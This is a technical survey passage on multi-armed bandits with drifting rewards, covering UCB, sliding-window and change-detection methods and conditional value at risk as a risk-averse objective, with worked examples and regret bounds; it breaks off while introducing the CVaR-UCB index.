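# Risk-averse multi-armed bandits with drifting rewards: conditional value at risk as the objective

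## The problem: repeated choice, changing rewards and the worst outcomes

A multi-armed bandit is a problem of repeated choice in which a learner picks one option at a time and sees only the outcome of that option. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, each of which pays out at random with its own unknown odds and amounts. Researchers call each option an arm, and each choice with its observed outcome a round. Thompson first posed the problem in 1933 for drug testing, and Robbins gave it a general form in 1952 (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, 2014). Researchers now also use it to model setting prices, routing data packets and choosing which advertisement to show.

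Most of the theory assumes that the learner wants the highest average reward and that the arms never change. Both assumptions can fail. A drug with a good average effect may still seriously harm one patient in ten, and the news stories that website visitors want to read change from week to week. A common way to account for such harm is to judge each arm by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of its worst outcomes. Earlier work on risk-averse bandits had mainly kept the reward distributions fixed. Benac and Godin (2021), in *Risk Averse Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, combined CVaR with changing distributions and, to the best of their knowledge, were the first to do so.

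### Regret and the upper-confidence index

If the learner always plays the arm with the best record so far (exploitation), it may never find out that another arm was merely unlucky in its first few pulls. If it keeps trying the other arms (exploration), it gives up reward whenever they turn out to be worse. Regret puts a number on how well a learner handles this conflict. Write $\mu_i$ for the mean reward of arm $i$, $\mu^*$ for the largest of these means, and $T_i(n)$ for the number of times the learner plays arm $i$ in $n$ rounds. Then

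$$R_n = \mu^* n - \sum_i \mu_i\, \mathbb{E}[T_i(n)] = \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[T_i(n)], \qquad \Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i .$$

The second form shows that a policy keeps regret low by rarely pulling poor arms. It can't avoid them entirely. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple rule, UCB1, that achieves logarithmic regret. The learner plays each arm once. After that, in each round $t$, it computes an index for every arm and plays the arm with the largest:

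$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}} .$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average reward from arm $i$ so far and $n_i$ is the number of pulls behind that average. The square root is a confidence margin whose size comes from a standard inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an average of $s$ pulls falls short of the true mean by $a$ or more is at most $e^{-2sa^2}$. Setting $a = \sqrt{2 \ln t / s}$ makes this bound $t^{-4}$, so the index very rarely lies below the true mean. The index is optimistic, so the learner may choose an arm because its average reward is high or because it has had too few pulls to rule out a high mean. At round 1,000 the margin is 1.18 for an arm with 10 pulls and 0.17 for an arm with 500. If the rewards span a wider range, the margin has to grow in proportion. Auer and colleagues proved that an arm with gap $\Delta_i$ receives at most $8 \ln n / \Delta_i^2$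 pulls on average, plus a small constant.

A cruder rule, ε-greedy, plays the arm with the best record except in a share ε of the rounds, when it picks an arm at random. With a constant ε, the random pulls never stop, so regret grows linearly. This is a defect when the reward distributions are fixed, but when they can change, the random pulls also give the learner fresh data on arms it would otherwise ignore.

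### Two kinds of change

The UCB1 guarantee depends on every arm keeping the same mean. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) explains that such rules keep regret low by soon giving up on poor arms, so they have almost no recent data when one of those arms becomes the best. The logarithm in the index grows too slowly to help much. An arm with 50 pulls has a margin of 0.53 at round 1,000, and if the learner does not pull it again, that margin takes until about round 4,300 to grow by a tenth.

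Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, stressed that an arm's distribution may change while nobody is playing it. They also used a stricter yardstick, dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best arm in each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu_t^* - \mathbb{E}[\mu_t(I_t)] \right),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $I_t$ is the arm played in round $t$ and $\mu_t^*$ is the highest mean in that round. The choice of yardstick matters a great deal. Suppose two arms have means of 0.9 and 0.1 and swap them halfway through the run. Either arm, held throughout, earns 0.5 per round on average, while a policy that switches at the right moment earns 0.9. A learner could match the best single arm and still lose 0.4 per round against the moving ideal.

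Work on changing bandits usually divides the changes into abrupt and gradual ones, as *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) does. In a piecewise-stationary environment the distributions stay fixed between change points, which the learner doesn't know, and jump at them. Under gradual drift they move a little every round. To limit how much can happen, Besbes and colleagues put a ceiling on the total movement of the means, the variation budget $V_T$:

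$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_i \left| \mu_{t+1}(i) - \mu_t(i) \right| \le V_T .$$

Strictly speaking, this condition also covers jumps. Two example problems illustrate the condition, each with two arms and a budget of 3. The means move throughout the run in one problem and only during the first third of the run in the other.

Jumps and drift still require different responses. After a jump, the old observations of the affected arm come from a distribution that no longer applies. A learner that knew when the jump happened could discard them, though finding that moment itself takes observations. Drift has no such moment. Besbes and colleagues describe the resulting tension as one between remembering and forgetting, because including more old observations makes an estimate less noisy but more biased.

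### Quantiles and CVaR

*A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) uses an everyday example to show why the mean may not be enough. Someone on the way to an important meeting may well prefer a route that takes slightly longer on average but varies less. Variance is one way to express that preference, but it penalizes unusually high rewards as much as unusually low ones, whereas CVaR depends only on the worst part of the distribution.

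Start with rewards, where the bad end is the lower tail. Let $X$ be the reward from an arm and let $\alpha$ be the tail share, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ means the worst tenth. The quantile

$$q_\alpha(X) = \inf\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

is the smallest value with at least a share $\alpha$ of the probability at or below it. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles up to that point:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(X)\, du .$$

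At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean. For a continuous distribution it equals the average of the outcomes at or below the quantile. When a single value carries a lump of probability, that shortcut can go wrong, because the lump may reach well beyond the worst tenth. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give an equivalent formula that counts only as much of the lump as fits:

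$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big( \mathbb{E}\big[X \mathbf{1}\{X \le q_\alpha\}\big] + q_\alpha \big(\alpha - P(X \le q_\alpha)\big) \Big).$$

The first term sums the values at or below the quantile, weighted by their probabilities ($\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise). The second subtracts the excess.

Finance has long used the quantile under the name value at risk, but it is a poor measure of risk. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each has a face value of 100 and a 6% chance of default. At the 10% level, each bond alone has a value at risk of zero, since the chance of default is below 10%. An investor who holds both has a 12% chance of losing 100, so the value at risk of the pair is 100, more than the sum of the separate values. The CVaR is 60 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than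 the sum, as one would expect from spreading the risk.

A loss is a reward with its sign reversed, $L = -X$, so the worst outcomes are in the upper tail and the learner wants a small CVaR instead of a large one. The CVaR itself changes only in sign, with $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\text{loss}}(L) = -\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)$. The optimistic end of a confidence interval is the upper end for rewards and the lower end for losses. Published formulas differ in both the sign and the level. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning under risk, uses rewards and the lower tail, while much of the literature follows the loss convention of *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999).

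| Work | Bad outcomes are | Level for the worst tenth | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | large losses | β = 0.90 | smaller |
| Tan and colleagues | large losses | α = 0.90 | smaller |
| Benac and Godin | large losses | α = 0.90 | smaller |
| Acerbi and Tasche (Expected Shortfall) | low rewards | α = 0.10 | smaller, after a change of sign |
| Trinh and colleagues | low rewards | τ = 0.10 | larger |

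Rockafellar and Uryasev also found the formula that makes CVaR convenient to compute. With $\alpha$ as the tail share, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\text{loss}}(L) = \min_{c} \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(L - c)^+\big] \right\}.$$

Here $c$ is a trial threshold, and $(L-c)^+$ is the overshoot, meaning the amount by which the loss exceeds $c$, or zero if it doesn't. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the overshoot over all outcomes, and dividing by $\alpha$ turns this into an average over the worst share only. Raising $c$ by a tiny amount increases the first term by that amount and decreases the second by the same amount times $P(L > c)/\alpha$. The expression therefore falls as long as more than a share $\alpha$ of the losses lie above $c$, and stops falling once $c$ reaches the quantile, so the minimum is there. Its value is the quantile plus the average overshoot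 beyond it, which is the average of the tail.

CVaR can be computed directly by finding the quantile and then averaging the losses beyond it. The formula instead takes an ordinary expectation for each candidate $c$ and minimises the resulting convex function over $c$, which also gives the quantile. With a sample, the sample average replaces $\mathbb{E}$. For rewards, the identity becomes a maximisation of $s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(s - X)^+]$ over $s$. The 1999 paper assumed that no single value has positive probability. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, by the same two researchers, extended the theory to discrete distributions.

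### A safe arm and an arm that can crash

Suppose the tail share is 0.1. Arm A gives a reward of 1 in every round, and arm B gives 3 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Arm A's mean and CVaR are both 1. Arm B has a higher mean, $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 10 = 1.7$, but its CVaR is −10 because every reward in its worst tenth is −10. A learner should therefore play B to maximise the mean, but A to maximise CVaR.

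Now let B's crash probability fall to 0.01. Its mean rises to $0.99 \times 3 - 0.01 \times 10 = 2.87$. The worst tenth now holds all the crashes, which make up 0.01 of the probability, and 0.09 of ordinary payments:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(B) = \frac{0.01 \times (-10) + 0.09 \times 3}{0.1} = 1.7 .$$

B is now better than A on both measures. Its worst tenth averages 1.7, the same as its old mean, because crashes make up a tenth of that worst tenth, just as they made up a tenth of all B's outcomes before. The threshold formula gives the same result. As losses, B's outcomes are 10 and −3, and with $c = -3$ the expression is $-3 + (0.01 \times 13)/0.1 = -1.7$, or 1.7 as a reward. Averaging every outcome at or below the quantile would give the wrong answer here. The quantile is 3 and no outcome exceeds it, so the result would be the overall mean, 2.87.

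For any crash probability $p$ up to 0.1, B's mean is $3 - 13p$ and its CVaR is $3 - 130p$. B has the better mean whenever $p$ is below about 15%, but the better CVaR only when $p$ is below about 1.5%. A change in $p$ moves the CVaR ten times as much as the mean, a factor of $1/\alpha$. Tan and colleagues state that, in general, CVaR can move by at most $1/\alpha$ times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, which is the average distance one has to shift probability to turn one into the other. Here that distance is $0.09 \times 13 = 1.17$ and the CVaR moved by 11.7, exactly the maximum. A variation budget on the means can also badly understate a change in risk. If the old B had turned into an arm that always pays 1.7, its mean would not have changed, but its CVaR would have risen by the same 11.7.

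In this example, a CVaR learner that stopped playing B before the change cannot detect it, because risk aversion keeps the learner from sampling B again. It still plays A and receives 1 in every round, although B would now give it a CVaR 0.7 higher. A learner that maximised the mean would have kept playing B and observed the crashes becoming rare.

Suppose the learner returns to B and pulls it 30 times. The old B would produce no crash in about 4% of such runs ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.042$), and the new B in about 74%. A run without a crash is therefore fair evidence that B has improved, but much weaker evidence that it has improved enough to beat A. With a crash probability of 2%, B's CVaR would be 0.4 and A would still be the better arm, yet more than half of such runs would contain no crash. If B has not changed, each pull loses 11 in CVaR compared with A, or 330 over the whole test, and the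 learner would need about 470 rounds on an improved B to make up that loss.

The learner must estimate the tail of an arm's reward distribution from few observations, since the worst tenth of 30 pulls is three outcomes. It must also detect when an arm's tail has changed, even when it has had good reason to avoid that arm.

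## How mean-reward bandits follow change

A learner that maximises mean reward can follow change by reducing the weight of old observations at a fixed rate, or by testing incoming rewards for a change and restarting when it detects one. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, call the first passive and the second active adaptation. The risk-averse methods in later sections use ideas from both. In this section, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a run has $K$ arms, $T$ rounds and $M$ changes.

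### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, computes an optimistic index from the last $\tau$ rounds only:

$$\bar{x}_i(\tau) + \sqrt{\frac{\xi \ln \min(t, \tau)}{N_i(\tau)}} .$$

Here $\bar{x}_i(\tau)$ is the average reward of arm $i$ within the window, $N_i(\tau)$ is the number of pulls in that average, and $\xi$ is a constant of about one half. If the learner ignores an arm, the arm's old pulls drop out of the window, so $N_i(\tau)$ falls and the margin widens until the learner tries the arm again. Discounted UCB, an earlier proposal by Kocsis and Szepesvári, has the same effect but phases old pulls out gradually. It multiplies each past reward, and each past pull in the count, by $\rho^{a}$, where $a$ is the observation's age in rounds and $\rho$ is slightly below 1. With $\rho = 0.999$, a pull from 1,000 rounds ago counts as 0.37 of a pull.

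Garivier and Moulines bounded the number of times sliding-window UCB plays an arm while another arm is better. The bound is roughly

$$C\,\frac{T \ln \tau}{\tau} + M\tau ,$$

where $C$ depends on the gap between the arms. The first term is the cost of relearning, since in each window the learner has to establish afresh that a poor arm is poor. The second is the cost of stale data, which can mislead the learner for up to $\tau$ rounds after each change. Setting $\tau = 2\sqrt{T \ln T / M}$ balances them and gives regret of order $\sqrt{MT \ln T}$. For a million rounds and five changes, the window is about 3,300 rounds. With $\xi = 1/2$, a learner would then pull an arm that is 0.3 worse than the best roughly 40 times per window, so four such arms would take up about 5% of all rounds. Passive forgetting therefore has a good deal of exploration built in.

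In one 10,000-round simulation, the third of three arms rose from a success probability of 0.4 to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. UCB1 coped well with the rise because it had pulled that arm rarely, so the arm's confidence margin was still wide. After the fall, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the arm that was now best. Both forgetting rules adjusted much faster. They also had lower regret than UCB1 in a second simulation, in which one arm's mean moved up and down smoothly.

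The $\sqrt{MT \ln T}$ guarantee treats the gaps between arms as fixed while $T$ grows. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, removed that condition and proved that sliding-window UCB can't avoid regret of order $T^{2/3}$ with any window length, even when the rewards change at most once. With a short window, the learner keeps discarding the evidence for a small gap, so it does badly when nothing changes and the best arm is only slightly better. A long window does badly when a change comes after the learner has sampled all arms equally, because one pull of the wrong arm can then raise its index above the others and keep it there until the old data expire. Other algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, on the same class of problems, so this is a weakness of the window itself. However, the result describes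 how regret grows with $T$, and for five arms and a million rounds the proven minimum is only about 2,000, so it is a weak argument against using a window at that scale.

### Detecting a change and starting again

*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) presents Monitored UCB (M-UCB), which keeps all its data until it detects a change.

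1. In a share $\gamma$ of the rounds, the learner pulls the arms in turn, whatever their indices. This is forced exploration, and it gives every arm one pull in each block of about $K/\gamma$ rounds.
2. In all other rounds, the learner plays the arm with the largest UCB1 index, computed from the data since the last restart.
3. Once an arm has at least $w$ pulls since the restart, the learner splits its latest $w$ rewards into an older and a newer half after every pull, and compares the two sums.
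4. If the sums differ by more than a threshold $b$, the learner discards the data on all arms and restarts.

The window $w$ counts pulls of one arm, whereas $\tau$ counted rounds.

The threshold $b$ comes from the same kind of inequality as the UCB1 margin. If nothing has changed, the chance that the two sums differ by more than $b$ is at most $2e^{-2b^2/w}$. A run has at most $KT$ tests, so setting $b = \sqrt{w \ln(2KT^2)/2}$ keeps the total probability of a false alarm below $1/T$. For $K = 5$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $w = 200$, $b \approx 55$. Each half contains 100 rewards, so the half-window means have to differ by about 0.55 before the learner restarts.

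Step 1 is necessary because a detector has nothing to work with on an arm that UCB1 has given up on. But forced pulls cost reward, and the right amount of them follows from a short calculation. If a forced pull costs at most 1, forced exploration costs at most about $\gamma T$ over the run. Now suppose that an ignored arm becomes the best. It gets one forced pull every $K/\gamma$ rounds, so refilling its window takes $wK/\gamma$ rounds, and each of these can also cost up to 1. With $M$ changes, the total is at most about

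$$\gamma T + \frac{MwK}{\gamma} .$$

The first term rises with $\gamma$ and the second falls. The sum is smallest where they are equal, at

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{MwK}{T}}, \qquad \text{with total cost } 2\sqrt{MwKT} .$$

For $M = 5$ and the values above, $MwK = 5{,}000$ and $\gamma^* = \sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.071$, so the learner should spend about 7% of its rounds on forced exploration. It loses about 71,000 rounds to this exploration and another 71,000 to delay, for a total of about 141,000, or 14% of the most it could possibly lose. An ignored arm gets one forced pull every 71 rounds and needs about 14,000 rounds to refill its window. Halving or doubling the share of forced exploration raises the total loss by only a quarter.

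A window of 200 is too short for the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which assumes that every change moves some arm's mean by a minimum amount. For these values of $K$, $T$ and $w$, that minimum exceeds 1, but the mean of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot move that far. The guarantee requires $w$ of about $345/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the size of the jump. For a jump of 0.5, that is nearly 1,400 pulls, and the best exploration share rises to about 19%. A learner that ranks arms by the worst tenth of their rewards has a further difficulty, because only about ten of the 100 rewards in each half of the 200-pull window belong to the tail.

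Cao and colleagues tested M-UCB on click data from Yahoo's front page, with six articles, 432,000 rounds and eight changes. Its regret was about 50% lower than that of two algorithms designed for adversarial rewards, and about 60% lower than that of the discounted and sliding-window rules. Cao and colleagues note that every jump in the data was below 0.1, whereas their theory requires jumps of at least 0.64 when $w = 800$. The detector probably contributed little to this result, because at their settings the half-window means would have to differ by about 0.27 to trigger a restart, which jumps below 0.1 should rarely have caused. The experiment is better evidence for UCB1 with forced exploration under mild change than for change detection.

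### Why regret grows like the square root of T

Garivier and Moulines proved that a learner cannot guarantee the logarithmic regret possible in a fixed environment if an arm can change while the learner is not playing it. Suppose a learner pulls a poor arm $N$ times in a run of $T$ rounds without changes. If we divide the run into about $N$ stretches of $T/N$ rounds, each contains about one of these pulls. If the arm then becomes the best during one typical stretch and returns to its old distribution afterward, the learner has too few new observations to notice, so it loses an amount of reward proportional to $T/N$.

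Every pull of the poor arm adds regret, so $N$ is at most proportional to the regret $R$ in the run without changes. The regret in the run with the temporary improvement is therefore at least $cT/R$, for some constant $c$. The product of the two regrets is at least $cT$, so at least one of them is $\sqrt{cT}$ or more. UCB1 has $R$ of order $\ln T$, so its regret can reach the order of $T/\ln T$ when an arm improves unnoticed. At a million rounds, leaving constants aside, that is about 72,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. A learner can't have the low regret of the fixed case and also be safe against change, because monitoring the poor arm adds regret even if nothing ever changes.

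The minimum regret rises with the number of arms and changes. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* proves a worst-case lower bound of order $\sqrt{KMT}$. M-UCB comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound for jumps of a given size, since $w$ then grows only like $\ln T$. The proof uses problems in which the arms differ very little, and the bound would hold even for a learner that knew when every change occurred. The minimum regret for a learner without that knowledge may therefore be higher.

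Gradual drift is harder still, because each change can be too small for the learner to detect before the next one comes. Besbes and colleagues showed that under a variation budget $V$ the best achievable regret grows like $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Their algorithm, Rexp3, restarts a standard bandit algorithm at fixed intervals, regardless of any evidence of change. A rough calculation gives the rate. If the learner restarts every $H$ rounds, learning adds about $\sqrt{KH}$ regret per block, or $T\sqrt{K/H}$ over the whole run. Drift within the blocks adds at most about $HV$ more. The two terms are equal at $H = K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, which makes the total of order $K^{1/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For five arms, a million rounds and $V = 5$, this is about 29,000, whereas five jumps would give $\sqrt{KMT} = 5{,}000$, again without constants.

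### Doing without the number of changes

The best $\tau$, $\gamma$ and $H$ all depend on how much the environment will change, which a learner seldom knows in advance. M-UCB also needs a guess at the smallest jump worth detecting, in order to set $w$. Besson and colleagues removed both requirements with an algorithm called GLR-klUCB. Its index, klUCB, is a version of UCB with a tighter confidence bound. Its detector is a generalised likelihood ratio test, which compares how well one mean explains all $n$ rewards of an arm with how well two means do, for every possible split point $s$. It triggers a restart when

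$$\max_{s} \Big[ s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat{\mu}_{1:s}, \hat{\mu}_{1:n}) + (n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat{\mu}_{s+1:n}, \hat{\mu}_{1:n}) \Big] \ge \ln \frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta_F} .$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_{1:s}$ is the average of the first $s$ rewards, $\delta_F$ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm, and $\mathrm{kl}(x,y) = x \ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$ measures how far apart two success probabilities are. Besson and colleagues recommend the simpler threshold shown here in practice, but their proof uses a larger one.

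Suppose an arm averages 0.5 over 100 pulls and 0.9 after that. With $\delta_F = 0.001$, the statistic crosses the threshold after about 60 new pulls. M-UCB with $w = 200$ would usually miss this jump, because 0.4 is below its threshold of 0.55. The likelihood ratio test has no fixed window, so it can detect small jumps as well as large ones, though small ones take longer. It needs more computation, since each test has to consider many split points.

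GLR-klUCB sets its exploration share from the number of restarts so far, so it doesn't need to know $M$. In the $k$-th stretch between restarts, the share is proportional to $\sqrt{kK \ln T / T}$, so it rises as the learner detects more changes. The regret is of order $\sqrt{KMT \ln T}$ for jumps of a given size, but only if the changes are far enough apart. For jumps of 0.4, five arms and a million rounds, the required spacing is on the order of 50,000 rounds.

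AdSwitch, by Auer and colleagues, had already achieved a similar rate without knowing $M$ or requiring such spacing. After eliminating an arm, it occasionally returns to it, picks a size of change at random and pulls the arm enough times in a row to detect a change of that size. Besson and colleagues note that AdSwitch's running time grows like $T^4$, and GLR-klUCB did much better in their experiments. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes a more general method, MASTER, which runs copies of a base algorithm over blocks of doubling length and restarts when tests show that the rewards are inconsistent with a fixed environment. The tests are valid in theory, but according to *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures*, an analysis in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) showed that they don't trigger in runs shorter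 than 143 billion rounds.

*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures* also compared several of these methods over 100,000 rounds with five arms, averaging the results of 2,000 runs. The changes came at random times and ranged in size from 0.1 to 0.4. DAB is the paper's own procedure, which can combine any suitable detector with any suitable bandit algorithm.

| Method | Regret, about 10 changes | About 316 changes | About 3,160 changes |
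|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, no detector | 7,563 | 13,877 | 17,044 |
| klUCB, no detector | 8,541 | 16,292 | 19,556 |
| M-UCB test with klUCB | 3,513 | 12,343 | 23,635 |
| MASTER | 13,289 | 14,764 | 16,481 |
| GLR-klUCB | 976 | 6,225 | 13,334 |
| DAB, likelihood ratio test with klUCB | 972 | 6,191 | 13,247 |

When there are few changes, the likelihood ratio test reduces the regret of klUCB by almost 90%. With a change every 32 rounds, it reduces regret by about a third, and the M-UCB test gives higher regret than using no detector. At that rate of change, the DAB procedures found only 2% to 6% of the changes. The experiment didn't include the sliding-window or discounted rules, so it doesn't show whether detecting changes works better than dropping or down-weighting old rewards.

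The evidence for forced exploration is weaker than the theory suggests. In runs of ten million rounds with about 126 changes, DAB had a regret of 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it. The paper presents this as a benefit, but with only 20 runs and standard deviations of 3,531 and 6,533, the difference could easily be due to chance. The average detection delay was the same with and without forced exploration. Forced exploration helps detect when an ignored arm improves while the others stay the same, and randomly generated changes may not produce that case often enough to show its value.

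Other researchers question whether a learner should react to every change. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) points out that a poor arm can change and remain poor, so the learner need not respond. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only the shifts severe enough to require a restart. Their procedure adapts to the number of such shifts and achieves the $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate without knowing either that number or $V$.

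More recent work extends detection to other kinds of bandit problem. *DAL* (2025) combines a detector, forced exploration and any standard bandit algorithm. It detects changes directly from the rewards of forced pulls, whereas MASTER detects them through violations of a regret guarantee. The 2026 paper *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* reports that learning which arms to probe can shorten the detection delay. The method also did well in experiments with gradual drift, although there is still no direct regret analysis for that case. Other researchers have built detectors for heavy-tailed rewards or used Bayesian updating to track the time since the last change.

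### Monitoring without noise

Most of the delay in M-UCB comes from noise, since the learner needs many pulls to tell a change from bad luck. However, Zhang (2026) proved in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that the overhead of monitoring does not become negligible even when rewards are nearly deterministic.

In the simplest case, rewards have no noise. One arm always pays 1/2. The other $K-1$ arms pay $1/2 - g$, but one of them may at some point rise to $1/2 + g$ and stay there. A single pull reveals the improvement. If the learner tries a randomly chosen poor arm with probability $p$ in each round, these probes add about $gpT$ to the regret. An improvement goes unnoticed for about $(K-1)/p$ rounds on average, which adds up to $g(K-1)/p$ more. The total is smallest at $p = \sqrt{(K-1)/T}$, where it equals $2g\sqrt{(K-1)T}$. This is the M-UCB trade-off with a window of one pull. For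 five arms and a million rounds, the learner needs to probe in only 0.2% of rounds, but its regret still grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Zhang proved that no policy can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Zhang's general result covers everything between no noise and full noise. Let $Q$ be a limit on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest reward variance among the arms. If the learner knows $Q$ and $V$, the best achievable regret is, up to a logarithmic factor,

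$$\min\Big\{T,\; K + \sqrt{KQ} + (KQVT)^{1/3} + \sqrt{KT}\,\min\{V, \sqrt{V}\}\Big\} .$$

The four terms in the sum account for the regret from trying each arm once, estimating fixed means, tracking drift in noisy rewards, and monitoring. At maximum noise, $Q = T/4$, the third term gives the familiar $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate. At $Q = 0$, the second and third terms vanish, but the monitoring term remains. For $K = 5$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $V = 5$, the expression falls from about 24,500 at maximum noise to about 5,000 with no noise.

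These rates apply when the learner is given the budgets. Zhang also showed that, even without noise, any single policy that isn't given $V$ must in some environment do worse than the known-budget rate by a factor of order $(T/K)^{1/4}$. A policy that monitors enough to guard against a change loses too much reward when nothing changes, while one that monitors less finds an improvement too late.

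## Learning the tail in a fixed environment

A learner that maximises CVaR needs more data than one that maximises the mean, even if the arms never change. Most of an arm's rewards lie above the tail, so they help the learner find where the tail begins but not how bad it is. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1 unless an example gives other values, and a larger CVaR is better.

Regret has the same form as before, except that the gap $\Delta_k$ is now the CVaR of the best arm minus that of arm $k$. The ideal policy always plays one arm, because a mixture of arms never has a higher CVaR than the best arm in it. This follows from the threshold formula, which makes the CVaR of rewards a maximum of averages. *Preference-centric Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) showed that for some other risk measures, a mixture can beat any one arm.

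### How many pulls a tail estimate needs

For rewards, the threshold formula gives the conditional value at risk as the maximum of $s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(s - X)^+]$ over the threshold $s$. The $\alpha$-quantile attains this maximum, and at that threshold the shortfall $(s-X)^+$ is zero for every reward above $s$. Only about $\alpha n$ of $n$ pulls therefore have a nonzero shortfall. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a thousand pulls contain about ten such observations, with a standard deviation of about three.

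The shortfall lies between 0 and 1 and is positive with probability at most $\alpha$, so its variance is at most $\alpha$. An average of $n$ shortfalls therefore has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. The formula divides this average by $\alpha$, so the bound for the estimate becomes $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. Apart from a constant factor, this is the precision of a mean estimated from $\alpha n$ pulls.

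A second argument uses less information about the tail and gives a larger count. It starts from the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. Liang and Luo (2023), in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures*, define it as the area between the two cumulative distribution functions $F$ and $G$, which is also the average gap between their quantiles:

$$d = \int |F(x) - G(x)|\, dx = \int_0^1 |q_u(F) - q_u(G)|\, du .$$

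Since CVaR averages the quantiles up to $\alpha$,

$$|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha |q_u(F) - q_u(G)|\, du \le \frac{d}{\alpha}.$$

The two sides are equal when all the movement is in the tail and in the same direction, as when arm B's crashes became rarer. If instead every reward moves by $d$, the CVaR moves by only $d$.

To turn this into a number of pulls, one needs to know how far a sample can stray from the true distribution. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the cumulative distribution function of $n$ observations lies within

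$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one at every point. For rewards between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance is then at most $c$ and the error in CVaR at most $c/\alpha$. The error shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so the factor $1/\alpha$ in the sensitivity becomes $1/\alpha^2$ in the number of pulls.

Suppose the learner's estimate must have at least a 95% chance of being no more than 0.1 too low. This involves only one side of the band, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$. The count in the table that uses the variance of the tail is based on a confidence margin from *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023). For a single estimate, this margin is $\sqrt{2L/(\alpha n)} + L/(\alpha n)$, where $L = \ln(1/\delta)$.

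| Tail share α | Tail observations per 1,000 pulls | Pulls needed, from the 1/α sensitivity | Pulls needed, from the tail's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 150 | 660 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 15,000 | 6,600 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1,500,000 | 66,000 |

The variance argument does worse at $\alpha = 1$ because it allows for a variance of 1, although rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it needs about 23 times fewer pulls. Both columns cover the worst possible distribution, so many arms will need fewer pulls.

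### CVaR-UCB

An optimistic learner needs an upper confidence bound on each arm's CVaR. The simplest way is to estimate the CVaR and add a margin of $c/\alpha$ times the range of the rewards, as Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi's U-UCB (2018) does. Tamkin, Keramati, Dann and Brunskill's CVaR-UCB (*Distributionally-aware exploration for CVaR bandits*, 2019) instead modifies the observed distribution and then computes the CVaR.

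1. For each arm, the learner computes the band width $c$ from the number of pulls.
2. It removes a share $c$ of the probability from the arm's lowest observed rewards and places it at $b$, the highest reward possible.
3. It computes the CVaR of this shifted distribution and plays the arm with the largest value.

In terms of quantiles, the index is

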